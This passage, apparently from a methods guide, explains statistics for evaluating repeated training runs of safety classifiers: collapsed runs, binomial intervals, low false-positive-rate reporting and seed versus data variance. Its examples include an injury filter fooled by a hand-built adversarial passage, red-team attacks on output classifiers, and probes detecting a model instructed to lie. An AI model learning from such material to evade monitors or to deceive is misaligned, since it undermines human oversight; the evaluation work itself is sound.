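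The median and the trimmed mean have the opposite problem. Both give 0.90, which describes a successful run well, but neither shows that a run failed. The trimmed mean discards the lowest and the highest run, which removes the failed one. The median would still be 0.90 if four of the ten runs had collapsed. These measures suit data with occasional measurement errors, which are unrelated to the quantity of interest, whereas a collapsed run is a real outcome of the recipe.

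An automatic outlier rule may not catch the failure either. In a sample of $n$ runs, no run can lie more than $(n-1)/\sqrt{n}$ sample SDs from the mean, because a distant run also increases the SD. For ten runs the limit is 2.85 SDs, which is where the collapsed run lies. A rule that flags runs more than three SDs from the mean therefore cannot flag any run in a sample of ten.

### What the SD measures when there are two groups

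Let a share $p$ of runs collapse. If the collapsed runs have mean $\mu_0$ and SD $\sigma_0$, and the others have mean $\mu_1$ and SD $\sigma_1$, the variance over all runs is

$$\sigma^2 = p(1-p)(\mu_1-\mu_0)^2 + p\,\sigma_0^2 + (1-p)\,\sigma_1^2.$$

The first term comes from the distance between the groups and the other two from the spread within them. For the UKP runs, the first term makes up 95% of the variance. The six good runs have a mean accuracy of 80.2% and an SD of 3.1 points, compared with 13.9 points for all ten. The larger SD mainly shows that some runs failed and is a poor measure of how much the good ones differ.

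The first term is largest when half the runs collapse and shrinks as more of them do, so a low SD can mean that nearly every run failed. Mosbach and colleagues mention this in a footnote, and their results include a likely example. On a task of deciding whether one sentence follows from another, the standard recipe had a mean accuracy of 50.9% and an SD of 4.5 points. Always giving the more frequent answer would have scored 53%, so most runs had evidently failed. A rival recipe had a mean of 65.3% and an SD of 7.9 points, so a reader who compared only the SDs would have preferred the standard recipe.

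### Reporting the collapse rate separately

Reporting the failed run separately from the other nine is clearer, for example: "One of ten runs collapsed (95% interval for the collapse rate: 0.3% to 44.5%). The other nine each had a TPR of 0.90." If the nine differed, the author would add their range or SD.

In *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025) used this approach to study how performance changes with model size. They trained small models on addition with hundreds of seeds, and reported both the share of runs that exceeded 20% accuracy and the mean accuracy of those runs. Reporting both shows whether the overall mean rose because fewer runs failed or because the successful runs improved. On a counting task, the overall mean fell over some ranges of model size, but the mean of the successful runs did not.

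The interval for the collapse rate comes from the binomial distribution. If each run collapses independently with probability $p$, the number of collapses in ten runs is binomial. The exact 95% interval, named after Clopper and Pearson, leaves out every $p$ that would make the observed count improbably high or low, with a probability below 2.5% on either side. For one collapse in ten, the lower limit is the $p$ at which one or more collapses would have a probability of 2.5%:

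$$1-(1-p)^{10} = 0.025, \quad\text{so}\quad p = 0.3\%.$$

The upper limit is the $p$ at which at most one collapse would have that probability:

$$(1-p)^{10} + 10\,p\,(1-p)^9 = 0.025, \quad\text{so}\quad p = 44.5\%.$$

The interval contains the true rate at least 95% of the time, whatever that rate is. The more familiar formula, the observed rate plus or minus 1.96 standard errors, would give −9% to 29%, which includes impossible negative rates and has too low an upper limit. The exact interval is wide because ten runs are too few to estimate a rate precisely. With ten collapses in 100 runs, the exact interval would be 4.9% to 17.6%.

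The count also depends on the definition of a collapse. Mosbach and colleagues call a run failed if its accuracy is no higher than that of always predicting the most frequent label. By this rule none of the ten UKP runs failed, because even the worst had an accuracy of 51.75%, just above the baseline of 51.5%. Nine of the ten runs on the Anthropic data failed, but the rule is unfair there because Gong and colleagues did not choose their thresholds to maximise accuracy. For a screening classifier, a better criterion would be an AUROC on validation data that is not clearly above 0.5, because AUROC does not depend on the threshold or on how common harmful outputs are.

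A fixed cutoff is simpler, but some runs may fall close to it. In *Below the Noise Floor*, Sumit, Haque and Sadeque (2026) trained small language models to choose the right software function for a request, and counted a run as collapsed if its accuracy was below 55%. One recipe, in which the small model learns partly from a larger one, gave accuracies of 31.5%, 48.7%, 62.2%, 81.1% and 82.0% in five runs. Two of these runs counted as collapsed, but with a cutoff of 65% there would have been three. The paper reports every accuracy, so readers can apply a different cutoff.

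Their results also show why the choice of measure matters. A run from another recipe had an accuracy of 0.9% and nearly always stopped before naming a function. It still had a perfect score for consistency, the share of requests for which the model gives the same answer to every rewording, because it failed on every rewording alike.

### When no run has collapsed

If none of $n$ runs collapsed, the collapse rate may still be well above zero. Runs that collapse with probability $p$ all succeed with probability $(1-p)^n$. The 95% upper limit is the $p$ at which this probability falls to 5%:

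$$(1-p)^n = 0.05, \quad\text{so}\quad p = 1 - 0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{3}{n}.$$

The approximation, known as the rule of three, holds because $\ln 0.05$ is almost exactly −3 and $\ln(1-p)$ is close to $-p$ for small $p$. All 5% is on one side because the lower limit is zero.

| Runs without a collapse | Exact upper limit | 3/n |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 63.2% | 100% |
| 5 | 45.1% | 60% |
| 10 | 25.9% | 30% |
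| 30 | 9.5% | 10% |
| 100 | 3.0% | 3% |

The harmful-response detector in the previous section trained normally with all three of its seeds, which rules out only collapse rates above 63%. Sumit and colleagues recommend two recipes partly because neither collapsed in four runs, but that rules out only rates above 53%. Comparing them with the recipe that collapsed twice in five runs also gives only weak evidence that they are more reliable. If two of nine runs were going to collapse whichever recipe was used, both would be among those five by chance 28% of the time.

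Resampling cannot replace this calculation, because it only reuses observed runs. If none of them collapsed, the bootstrap interval for the collapse rate is 0% to 0%, as it would be with any method that only reorders or omits observed runs. Adding a little random noise to each resampled result would not help, because the new values would be near the results of the successful runs, not near zero.

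If the recipe in the worked example collapses in 10% of runs, a developer who trains it ten times will see no collapse with probability $0.9^{10}$, or 35%. Without a collapse, all ten TPRs would be 0.90, the SD would be zero, and the bootstrap interval for the mean would run from 0.90 to 0.90, but the binomial upper limit on the collapse rate would still be 26%. With smooth skew, by contrast, even a small sample usually shows some of the spread.

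### Whether to drop failed runs

The argument for leaving out failed runs is that nobody would deploy them. Testing a filter on ten typical harmful outputs would be enough to catch one that flags nothing, since a working filter with a TPR of 0.90 would miss all ten with a probability of only $0.1^{10}$. The developer would notice the failure and train again with another seed, so only the performance of successful runs matters to users. Retraining often takes little extra compute, too. If runs collapse with probability $p$, it takes $1/(1-p)$ attempts on average to get a successful one, which is 1.1 attempts at a rate of 10% and 1.8 at 44.5%. Dodge and colleagues found that failures were often visible early in training, on one task halfway through the first pass over the data, so a developer can stop a failed run before it finishes.

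This argument depends on the check catching every failure. Two of RoBERTa's Anthropic runs flagged about 90% of the persuasive arguments and would have passed a test containing only positive examples. They also flagged about 87% of the other arguments, so the check must include harmless outputs too. A classifier can also pass on validation data and fail on a kind of text that the validation data lacks.

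Dropping failed runs overstates the recipe's reliability. Someone who reads "TPR 0.90, SD 0" will expect a single training run to produce a working filter. If they retrain automatically every week without checking the result, a 10% collapse rate will give them about five useless filters a year. Dropping failed runs can also change which of two recipes looks better. A recipe that reaches a TPR of 0.92 but collapses half the time would rank above one that always reaches 0.90, even though a developer with the budget for only one large training run should prefer the second.

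Excluding runs also lets authors improve their reported results. Even if all ten runs come from the same normal distribution, dropping the lowest raises the mean by 0.17 SDs on average. An author who sees the test results before deciding which runs "failed" can gain that much even if no run really failed.

Excluding a failed run is fair if the claim is about the classifier a developer would deploy after a check, and the author applies the same check. The author should fix the exclusion rule before looking at test results, base it only on training or validation data, and apply it to every recipe in the comparison. The paper should also report the number of runs removed and the total number of runs, with the binomial interval. The same applies to filtering out failed seeds before a bootstrap, as with the Gemini probes in a later section. If the claim is about the recipe, for instance that it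 trains reliably, failed runs are part of the result and must stay in. If a run stopped because of a power cut, the author can repeat it with the same seed, because the failure had nothing to do with the recipe.

A developer who finds collapses can also change the recipe, as the BERT researchers did. Gong and colleagues trained for two passes at a learning rate 2.5 times the one that Mosbach and colleagues recommend for BERT, and did not search for better settings, so some of their failures may have been avoidable. However, they would need 59 runs without a failure to show that a new recipe has brought the collapse rate below 5%.

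## Very low error rates in a filter for violent story completions

A training run can also produce a classifier whose errors are too rare to measure. Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, had this problem with a classifier that kept injuries out of machine-written stories. The classifier is small and old by current standards, but *Adversarial training for high-stakes reliability* (Ziegler, Nix and colleagues, 2022) gives the counts behind its error rates.

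### Two missed injuries

A language model trained on fan fiction read three sentences of a story and proposed a fourth. The classifier then estimated the probability that the new sentence introduced or worsened a physical injury. If this probability was above a threshold, the model proposed another sentence, for up to 100 attempts.

The researchers wanted the strictest threshold that hardly reduced the quality of the stories. They asked people to compare filtered with unfiltered completions, where a 50% preference for the filtered ones means no loss of quality. They chose the lowest threshold at which the 95% confidence interval for this preference stayed above 48%. This was about 0.002, so the classifier rejected any sentence it gave more than about a 0.2% chance of involving injury.

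The classifier had four versions. The baseline was trained on ordinary completions, and each later version added another batch of adversarial examples, which are texts written to fool the classifier. The test set held 100,033 new completions, of which reviewers judged 2,447 injurious.

| Training data | Threshold | Injuries missed | FPR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 0.174% | 2 of 2,447 | 25.5% |
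| + hand-written adversarial examples | 0.208% | 3 of 2,447 | 27.0% |
| + automatic paraphrases of these | 0.174% | 2 of 2,447 | 27.8% |
| + examples written with a word-replacement tool | 0.18% | 2 of 2,447 | 24.5% |

Without a filter, 2.4% of completions were injurious. With the baseline classifier, Ziegler and colleagues estimated a rate of 0.003%, which they describe as near the limit of what they could measure. This estimate is consistent with two missed injuries among the roughly 72,700 completions that the classifier accepted. For a count of two, the exact 95% interval is 0.24 to 7.2, so the true rate could be from about 0.0003% to 0.01%. The abstract of the later conference version omits the 0.003% figure.

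That interval assumes the labels are correct. Two reviewers labelled each test completion and disagreed on 391 of them. A third reviewer settled these cases, but deciding a few of them differently could have doubled the number of misses or removed them all.

### Twenty-five runs behind each result

Ziegler and colleagues trained each of the four versions 25 times, using five seeds at each of five learning rates. For each version, they kept the run that missed the smallest share of injuries on validation data and reported test results only for that run.

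None of the error bars show variation between seeds. The bars on the time contractors needed to fool each classifier are bootstrap intervals, and those on the miss rates for adversarial examples are Bayesian intervals that reflect the number of test items. The conference's checklist asks whether authors report error bars, "e.g., with respect to the random seed", and the answer in the paper is yes. A reader who relied on the checklist could easily think the bars show variation between seeds.

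The published results therefore do not show how much the FPR varied between seeds, whether any of the 25 runs failed, or how a typical run compares with the selected one. The FPRs in the table range from 24.5% to 27.8%, a spread much larger than the sampling error of 0.14 percentage points from about 97,600 harmless completions. But this spread cannot be attributed to the seed, because the four versions also differ in training data, threshold and, in one case, learning rate.

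The discarded runs could have helped to estimate the spread between seeds. If that spread is similar at all five learning rates, pooling the five SDs gives 20 degrees of freedom and, for normally distributed results, an SD accurate to about 16%. Pooling would work well for the FPR but badly for the miss rate on ordinary completions, because when runs miss two injuries on average, a single run will quite often miss none or four by chance.

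### A more cautious second account

Later in 2022, Daniel Ziegler revised the team's assessment in a forum post (dmz, *Takeaways from our robust injury classifier project*, 2022). The team had aimed for a system that never produced an injurious completion as far as they could tell, and he writes that they "fell well short of that target". Randomly sampled completions still included failures, and adversarial training had not reduced the rate of these failures. He also regrets the overly positive tone of the team's original announcement.

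After the paper appeared, a colleague took about 40 minutes to find an obvious failure, using the team's rewriting tools to construct a passage in which a character's eyes explode and he dies instantly. The classifier gave the passage a 0.10% probability of injury, below even the strict threshold.

This does not contradict the 0.003% rate, which applies to completions drawn at random from one language model. An interval calculated from random completions, however many seeds it covers, does not limit the failures someone can find by searching for them.

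### Why AUROC is a poor guide at low false positive rates

The injury filter could reject a quarter of harmless sentences because the language model simply wrote another. A chat service that refuses a legitimate request has annoyed its user, so its filter may have to stay near an FPR of 0.1%. At such rates the AUROC is almost useless. For $m$ harmful outputs, and ignoring ties,

$$\mathrm{AUROC} = 1 - \frac{1}{m}\sum_{j=1}^{m} f_j,$$

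where $f_j$ is the share of harmless outputs that score above harmful output $j$. This is also the lowest FPR at which the filter can catch that output. If $f_j$ is 0.1% for every harmful output, the AUROC is 0.999, and if it is 1%, the AUROC is 0.990. Both look excellent, but at an FPR of 0.1% the first filter catches everything and the second catches nothing.

The part of the ROC curve at FPRs up to 0.1% contributes at most 0.001 to the AUROC. This is about the SD between seeds for the harmful-response detector described earlier, so seed variation in the AUROC could hide an improvement at these FPRs.

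The best-known version of this argument comes from privacy research. Carlini, Chien and colleagues (2021), in *Membership Inference Attacks From First Principles*, studied attacks that guess whether a given record was in a model's training data. They imagine an attack that identifies 0.1% of the records with certainty and guesses on the rest. This is a serious breach for the people concerned, yet the attack's AUROC is only 0.5005 (the paper gives about 51%). By contrast, a real attack they tested was right 60% of the time on a balanced set, but its TPR was zero at an FPR of 0.1%.

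Carlini and colleagues recommend reporting the TPR at a fixed low FPR and drawing the ROC curve on logarithmic axes. *PSA*, a post for alignment researchers, applies this advice to classifiers that detect misaligned behaviour and asks for TPRs at FPRs of 0.001, 0.01 and 0.05. It responds to an Anthropic post about detecting models with hidden harmful behaviour, in which nearly all the classifiers had AUROCs of about 99%. The Anthropic post's graphs zoomed in on FPRs from 0% to 5%, so readers could estimate the TPR at an FPR of 1% but not at 0.1%. A reply to *PSA* provided a logarithmic plot and the three TPRs.

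Privacy researchers still follow the convention of comparing attacks by their TPR at a low FPR. *Generalization and Membership Inference Attack a Practical Perspective* (2026) uses an FPR of 0.1%. *LeakBoost* (2026) also reports the partial area under the curve, which covers only low FPRs, and argues that it is more stable than the TPR at one point. This is plausible because an average over many thresholds depends less on any single test item. But a partial area up to an FPR of 0.1% depends on the same few harmless items as the TPR at 0.1%.

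FPRs below 1% take up a hundredth of a linear axis, but on a logarithmic axis the range from 0.1% to 1% is as wide as the range from 10% to 100%. A logarithmic TPR axis suits privacy attacks, whose TPRs are often tiny, but is less suitable for a good filter because it puts TPRs of 0.90 and 0.99 almost on top of each other. Plotting the miss rate on a logarithmic axis, or the TPR on a logit axis, separates them.

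### Ten harmless outputs that set the threshold

A developer who wants an FPR of 0.001 and has 10,000 harmless validation outputs will place the threshold so that ten of them score above it. As with the harmful-response detector, the sampling error in the validation outputs carries over to the FPR on new outputs. As a share of the target FPR $f$, with $N$ harmless outputs, this error is about

$$\sqrt{\frac{1-f}{Nf}}.$$

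For $f = 0.001$ and $N = 10{,}000$ this is $\sqrt{0.999/10}$, or 32%. The table shows the three FPRs that the appeal to alignment researchers recommends.

| Target FPR | Outputs above the threshold, of 10,000 | Relative error | 95% range of the true FPR | Harmless outputs needed for a 10% error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 500 | 4.4% | 0.046 to 0.054 | 1,900 |
| 0.01 | 100 | 9.9% | 0.008 to 0.012 | 9,900 |
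| 0.001 | 10 | 32% | 0.0005 to 0.0017 | 99,900 |

These figures assume independent outputs, not several from each conversation.

Measuring the FPR on a second set of 10,000 harmless outputs adds a similar error. The expected number of false alarms is still ten, but the SD is now $\sqrt{10+10} = 4.5$, and the count is between 3 and 20 about 96% of the time. A filter set to an FPR of 0.001 can easily have a measured FPR of 0.0005 or 0.002 even if nothing went wrong in training. If all runs share these outputs, the spread across seeds leaves out part of this error.

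### Five runs on two scales

Suppose we train a classifier five times with the same recipe, set each run's threshold for an FPR of 0.001, and test each run on 10,000 harmless outputs. The runs produce 5, 10, 10, 20 and 100 false alarms, which are FPRs of 0.0005, 0.001, 0.001, 0.002 and 0.01. Errors in setting the threshold and measuring the FPR could explain the first four results, but not the last.

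The mean is 0.0029 and the SD is 0.0040, so a bar of one SD begins at −0.0011. Negative FPRs are impossible.

The alternative is to calculate the mean and SD of the logarithms and convert back. The centre is then the geometric mean $g$, and the SD becomes a factor $d$:

$$g = \exp\left(\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\ln x_i\right), \qquad d = \exp(s_{\ln x}).$$

The bar runs from $g/d$ to $g \times d$. Here $g$ is 0.0016 and $d$ is 3.1, so it runs from 0.0005 to 0.005.

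| Summary of the five runs | Ordinary scale | Log scale |
|---|---|---|
| Centre | 0.0029 | 0.0016 |
| One SD either side | −0.0011 to 0.0069 | 0.0005 to 0.0050 |
| 95% confidence interval for the centre | −0.0021 to 0.0079 | 0.0004 to 0.0065 |
| 95% prediction interval for the next run | −0.009 to 0.015 | 0.00005 to 0.05 |

The log scale gives possible values and fits the shape of the data better. It reduces the sample skewness from 1.43, close to the maximum of 1.5 for five values, to 0.85. But the prediction interval still assumes that the logarithms are normally distributed. The interval for the next run covers a thousandfold range, so the advice to a developer is to train more runs.

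The logit serves the same purpose for TPRs close to 1. The eight skewed TPRs in the first section, seven between 0.94 and 0.99 and one at 0.85, had an ordinary SD bar from 0.913 to 1.007. Calculating the bar on logits and converting back gives 0.934 to 0.990, which stays below 1 but still leaves the run at 0.85 far outside. For small rates, logits and logarithms give nearly identical results because $1-p$ is close to 1.

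### What the log scale hides

The log-scale centre, which is the geometric mean, underestimates the number of false alarms. If a service spreads a million harmless outputs evenly over the five filters, they will block 2,900 in total, which is the arithmetic mean FPR times a million. The geometric mean would give only about 1,600, because taking logarithms reduces the influence of the run with an FPR of 0.01, which causes 69% of the false alarms.

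The choice of scale can reverse a comparison. Suppose every run of a second recipe has an FPR of 0.002. On the log scale, this recipe looks worse than the first, because its centre is 0.002 and the first recipe's is 0.0016. But it would block only 2,000 of the million harmless outputs, while the first would block 2,900. If the two recipes catch equally many harmful outputs, a developer should prefer the second.

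If the rates follow a lognormal distribution, one can estimate the arithmetic mean as $g \times \exp(s_{\ln x}^2/2)$. This gives 0.0030 here, close to the observed 0.0029. However, the correction depends heavily on the assumed upper tail, and it is simpler to report the arithmetic mean alongside the log-scale bar, as in this caption: "Bars: geometric mean, multiplied and divided by one log-scale SD, five seeds. Arithmetic mean: 0.0029."

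### Rates of exactly zero or one

A run without a single false alarm has a measured FPR of zero, and zero has no logarithm. Leaving the run out would remove the best result and make the recipe look worse. A common remedy is to add a half to both counts. For $x$ false alarms among $n$ harmless outputs, the adjusted logit is

$$\ln\frac{x+0.5}{n-x+0.5}.$$

The formula also works for a TPR of exactly 1. But when the measured FPR is zero, the adjusted value depends only on the size of the test set. For the same classifier, it can correspond to an FPR of 0.00005 with 10,000 harmless outputs and 0.0005 with 1,000.

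A single zero count can also dominate the SD. If the best of the five runs had produced no false alarms in 10,000 instead of five, then with a half added to all counts, the factor $d$ would rise from about 3 to about 7, making the recipe look far more erratic.

In a figure, it is better to draw such a run as an open symbol at the edge of the axis, with its binomial upper limit (about 0.0003 for no false alarms in 10,000, by the rule of three). For a numerical summary, an author can fit a model to the counts themselves:

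$$x_i \sim \mathrm{Binomial}(n, p_i), \qquad \operatorname{logit}(p_i) \sim \mathrm{Normal}(\mu, \tau^2).$$

Here $p_i$ is the true FPR of run $i$, and $\tau$ is the SD between runs on the logit scale after allowing for the limited number of test items. A count of zero false positives needs no adjustment because a small $p_i$ can produce it. The model treats the runs' counts as independent, which is only approximately right if the runs share a test set. Five runs would give an imprecise estimate of $\tau$.

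A collapsed run that flags nothing also has an FPR of zero, so an author should check the TPR before entering a zero FPR in such a model.

### Output classifiers in use

Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers operate at much lower FPRs than the injury filter. They screen conversations with the company's Claude models for help with weapons of mass destruction. In *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), the first version raised the refusal rate by 0.38 percentage points on 5,000 sampled conversations. This is a net increase of 19 refusals, so the sampling error is at least 0.09 points.

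*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes a successor that needs less compute. A linear probe on the language model's internal activations scores every exchange and passes about 5.5% of them to a second classifier, a fine-tuned language model. The system then decides whether to flag those exchanges based on a weighted average of the two scores. In a month-long trial on real traffic, it flagged 0.05% of queries. That rate includes justified refusals as well as false positives, so if nearly all the traffic was harmless, the FPR can hardly be higher than 0.05%.

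For several comparisons, Cunningham and colleagues set the threshold so that each classifier refused 0.1% of conversations in WildChat, a public collection of chatbot logs, and then compared how many attacks succeeded. This is close to reporting the TPR at a fixed low FPR. On production traffic, two systems set this way refused 0.073% and 0.038% of queries. These figures illustrate how far a refusal rate can move when the data change, but they don't measure seed variation, because the two systems differ in design.

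Cunningham and colleagues do not report results from repeated training runs, so the variation in these rates between seeds is unknown. They also give no intervals for their main measure of robustness, the number of serious vulnerabilities that hired attackers found per thousand queries. Attackers found one in about 198,000 queries to the final system and 13 in 695,000 queries to the oldest. If every query to either system had the same small chance of exposing a vulnerability, the final system would have had one or none of the 14 about 15% of the time. The nearly fourfold difference in rates is therefore weaker evidence of improved robustness than it appears.

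Repeated training would be practical for at least the first stage of the system, the linear probe. Cunningham and colleagues describe training linear probes as extremely efficient, and they tested several variants at once on the same activations. They could train the probe with many seeds, reset the threshold each time and measure the refusal rate on the same recorded traffic. Repeatedly fine-tuning the second classifier would take more compute, but without it the measured spread would include only variation from the first stage.

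## A lie detector trained 64 times per setting

In *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026) measured separately how much a classifier's result varies with the seed and with the data. They trained a lie detector 64 times in each of 1,120 settings, using eight random draws of the data and eight seeds for each draw. The detector is a small probe, so each run took only about 23 seconds of GPU time, and all 71,680 runs took 458 hours.

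### Eight draws and eight seeds

Goyal and colleagues studied how much data, computing power and access to a model's internals an outside auditor needs. In one of their tests, the auditor has to decide whether a language model's reply is a lie. A user asks, for example, whether Bishkek is the name of a city, and a hidden instruction tells the model either to answer truthfully or to deceive. A reply counts as a lie if the model was told to deceive and gave a wrong answer about a statement it otherwise judges correctly. The probe receives the question and the reply but not the hidden instruction.

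The settings differ in which of four open-weight language models generated the replies, how much of that model's internals the probe receives, how many replies the probe trains on (100 to 3,000), and how many parameters the probe has (1,186 to 30,000). With the most data and the largest probe, the mean AUROC was 0.863 for probes given only the text and 0.981 for probes also given the model's word probabilities and one of its hidden layers.

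Each data draw randomly splits 482 statements into 337 for training and 145 for testing, then selects the training replies. The optimisation seed sets the probe's initial weights and which units dropout randomly switches off during training. The eight runs on one draw therefore use the same training and test replies, while runs on different draws share only some.

### Two bands that show different things

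Goyal and colleagues draw two bands around the mean of the 64 runs. For the first, they average the results from the eight seeds within each draw and calculate a 95% t interval from the eight averages. For the second, they calculate the SD across the eight seeds in each draw, average the eight SDs, and shade one average SD on either side of the mean.

The first band shows the precision of the mean and the second shows the spread of runs on the same data, but they can look alike. With eight draws, the half-width of the t interval is $2.365/\sqrt{8} = 0.84$ SDs, so the bands are almost equally wide if both sources of variation have the same SD.

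Across all settings, the median SD was 0.0071 for the averages of the eight draws and 0.0081 for the seeds. Their relative size varies by setting, as these examples with 3,000 training replies show.

| Probe reads | Parameters | SD across draw averages | SD across seeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text only | 30,000 | 0.011 | 0.005 |
| Text only | 1,186 | 0.010 | 0.018 |
| Text, word probabilities, one hidden layer | 30,000 | 0.003 | 0.004 |
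| Text, word probabilities, one hidden layer | 1,186 | 0.007 | 0.029 |

The smallest probes vary most between seeds. The SD of AUROC across seeds was highest, at 0.131, when a probe of this size was trained on 100 replies from the language model Qwen. The mean AUROC in that setting was about 0.9, judging from the results for larger probes, so an error bar of one SD would extend above 1, the maximum possible. The results must therefore be skewed, and some runs probably failed. The part of this probe that reads the hidden layer is only three units wide, so if one unit stops responding during training, only two remain.

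### Why more seeds cannot replace more data

A simple model separates the sources of variation. Let $Y_{ij}$ be the AUROC of the run with data draw $i$ and seed $j$:

$$Y_{ij} = \mu + D_i + S_j + E_{ij}.$$

Here $\mu$ is the mean over all possible draws and seeds. The term $D_i$ is how much draw $i$ shifts every run that uses it, and $S_j$ is how much seed $j$ shifts every run that uses it. The remainder $E_{ij}$ is the shift specific to seed $j$ on draw $i$. These three terms are independent, with variances $\sigma_D^2$, $\sigma_S^2$ and $\sigma_E^2$.

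For most neural networks, $S_j$ is probably small. Jordan confirmed an earlier finding that a minute change in the initial weights is enough to produce the full variation between runs, so a seed that works well on one data set has no particular reason to work well on another. Leaving $S_j$ out, the average of $m$ seeds on a single draw has the variance

$$\mathrm{Var}(\bar{Y}) = \sigma_D^2 + \frac{\sigma_E^2}{m}.$$

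More seeds shrink only the second term. All $m$ runs share the same $D_i$, so averaging them leaves it unchanged, and the variance stays above $\sigma_D^2$ no matter how large $m$ is. Only more draws can reduce the first term. With $k$ independent draws and $m$ seeds on each, the variance is $\sigma_D^2/k + \sigma_E^2/(km)$.

An extreme case is a method with no randomness in training. *Andrew Gelman on Uncertainty in AI Evaluations* (2025) quotes the statistician Andrew Gelman, who recommends rerunning a model from different starting points but regards the resulting spread as only an approximate lower bound on the uncertainty. His example is fitting a line by least squares, which gives the same answer from any starting point. Goyal and colleagues also fitted a logistic regression, which performed about as well as their best probes. Its result depends only on the data draw, so eight seeds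 would have given an SD of zero.

The published SDs give a rough idea of the sizes of the two parts. An average over eight seeds still contains some seed noise, so the variance of the draw averages is $\sigma_D^2 + \sigma_E^2/8$. If the two medians came from the same setting, $\sigma_E$ would be 0.0081 and

$$\sigma_D = \sqrt{0.0071^2 - \frac{0.0081^2}{8}} = 0.0065.$$

The next table uses these values to compare ways of spending the runs, assuming independent draws.

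| Draws | Seeds per draw | Total runs | SE of the mean AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 64 | 64 | 0.0066 |
| 8 | 1 | 8 | 0.0037 |
| 8 | 8 | 64 | 0.0025 |
| 64 | 1 | 64 | 0.0013 |

Eight runs, each on its own draw, estimate the mean more precisely than 64 runs on one draw. The most precise design uses a new draw for every run, but it cannot show how much of the spread comes from the data and how much from the seed. Goyal and colleagues chose the eight-by-eight design to separate the two. Neither of their bands is meant for a developer who will collect data once and train once, because that developer's result varies with both the data and the seed. The SD of that result is $\sqrt{0.0065^2 + 0.0081^2} = 0.010$, which is larger than the SD from either source alone.

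### The design effect

Treating the 64 runs as independent would make the interval too narrow. The correlation between two runs on the same draw is

$$\rho = \frac{\sigma_D^2}{\sigma_D^2+\sigma_E^2}.$$

If $\sigma^2 = \sigma_D^2 + \sigma_E^2$ is the variance of a single run, then $\sigma_D^2 = \rho\sigma^2$ and $\sigma_E^2 = (1-\rho)\sigma^2$. Substituting these into the variance of the mean gives

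$$\frac{\sigma_D^2}{k} + \frac{\sigma_E^2}{km} = \frac{\sigma^2}{km}\,\bigl[1+(m-1)\rho\bigr].$$

The factor in brackets is the design effect, a term from survey research, where people in the same household or village tend to give similar answers. It is 1 if the runs are independent and $m$ if all runs on a draw give the same result. With the values above, $\rho$ is 0.39 and the design effect is $1 + 7 \times 0.39 = 3.7$, so the 64 runs give about as much information as 17 independent ones.

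Goyal and colleagues calculated that an interval from all 64 runs would be narrower than their interval from eight averages by a median factor of 2.1. Part of the difference comes from the t factor, which is 2.365 for eight averages and 2.00 for 64 runs. The rest corresponds to a correlation of about 0.3 between runs in the same average.

Even the wider interval may be too narrow, because the draws are not independent either. Each is a new split of the same 482 statements, so any two draws share about 70% of their training statements and 30% of their test statements. If results from two splits have correlation $r$, the usual estimate of the squared SE, $s^2/k$, should be replaced by $s^2\left(\frac{1}{k} + \frac{r}{1-r}\right)$. A rule of thumb from Nadeau and Bengio sets $r$ to the share of the data used for testing, here 0.3, which would widen the interval by another factor of 2.1. The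 published interval therefore describes how results vary across new splits of these statements better than how they would vary across new collections of statements.

### When a seed is poor on every draw

The assumption that $S_j$ is negligible may fail for the smallest probes. In the last row of the table of SDs, the SD across seeds is 0.029. If seed noise were independent across draws, it alone would give the eight averages an SD of about $0.029/\sqrt{8} = 0.010$, but the observed SD is 0.007.

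One possible explanation is that every draw uses the same eight seeds, and some of those seeds give poor initial weights whatever the data. A poor seed would lower all eight averages equally, so it would not add to the differences between them. Another is chance, since SDs from eight values are imprecise.

If the seeds do recur, the full variance of the mean is

$$\frac{\sigma_D^2}{k} + \frac{\sigma_S^2}{m} + \frac{\sigma_E^2}{km},$$

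and an interval calculated from the draw averages leaves out the middle term. Using new seeds for each draw avoids the problem, because $S_j$ then varies between draws and becomes part of the remainder.

### Test items that all runs share

In most studies with repeated training, all runs use one test set, and averaging more runs does not remove the error that this set causes in all of them. For a TPR of $p$ measured on $m$ independent harmful outputs, the binomial formula gives the standard error from the choice of outputs:

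$$\mathrm{SE}_{\text{test}} = \sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{m}}.$$

Suppose eight runs have a mean TPR of 0.90 and an SD of 0.02 on the same 200 harmful outputs. The standard error from the runs is $0.02/\sqrt{8} = 0.007$. The binomial standard error for 200 outputs is $\sqrt{0.9 \times 0.1/200} = 0.021$, three times as large. With 800 runs, the standard error from the runs would fall to 0.0007, but the binomial standard error would not change.

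The binomial figure is an upper limit for the shared error. How close the true value comes to it depends on whether the runs agree about individual outputs. Let $q$ be the share of all possible runs that flag a given output. The binomial variance then has two parts:

$$p(1-p) = \mathrm{Var}(q) + \mathrm{E}[q(1-q)].$$

$\mathrm{Var}(q)$ measures how much the outputs differ in difficulty, which affects all runs alike. $\mathrm{E}[q(1-q)]$ measures how often runs disagree about the same output. This disagreement adds to the spread between runs, and averaging over runs reduces it.

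If all runs always agree, $q$ is 0 or 1 for every output, and the shared error is at its maximum, 0.021. Disagreement can't normally add more to the variance between runs than the observed $0.02^2 = 0.0004$, so at least $0.00045 - 0.0004 = 0.00005$ of the binomial variance is shared, for a standard error of at least 0.007. Including the error from the eight runs, the total standard error is between 0.010 and 0.022.

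For the AUROC, the usual tool is the DeLong method, which statisticians published in 1988. It uses the shares $f_j$ from the AUROC formula in the previous section and their counterparts $g_i$, the share of harmful outputs that score below harmless output $i$. With $m$ harmful and $n$ harmless outputs,

$$\mathrm{SE}_{\text{test}} = \sqrt{\frac{s_f^2}{m} + \frac{s_g^2}{n}},$$

where $s_f$ and $s_g$ are the SDs of these shares. In the ten-output example from the first section, the shares are 0, 0, 0.2, 0.2 and 0.6 for the harmful outputs, and the harmless ones have the same five values. Both variances are 0.06, so the standard error is $\sqrt{0.06/5 + 0.06/5} = 0.15$. The AUROC of 0.80 is therefore very uncertain.

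Both formulas assume independent outputs. Goyal and colleagues have 6 to 12 replies per statement, for a total of roughly 1,500 to 1,700 replies to the 145 test statements for each language model. The design effect applies here too, with replies in place of runs and statements in place of draws. With 11 replies per statement and a correlation of 0.3, the design effect would be 4, and 1,600 replies would carry as much information as 400 independent ones.

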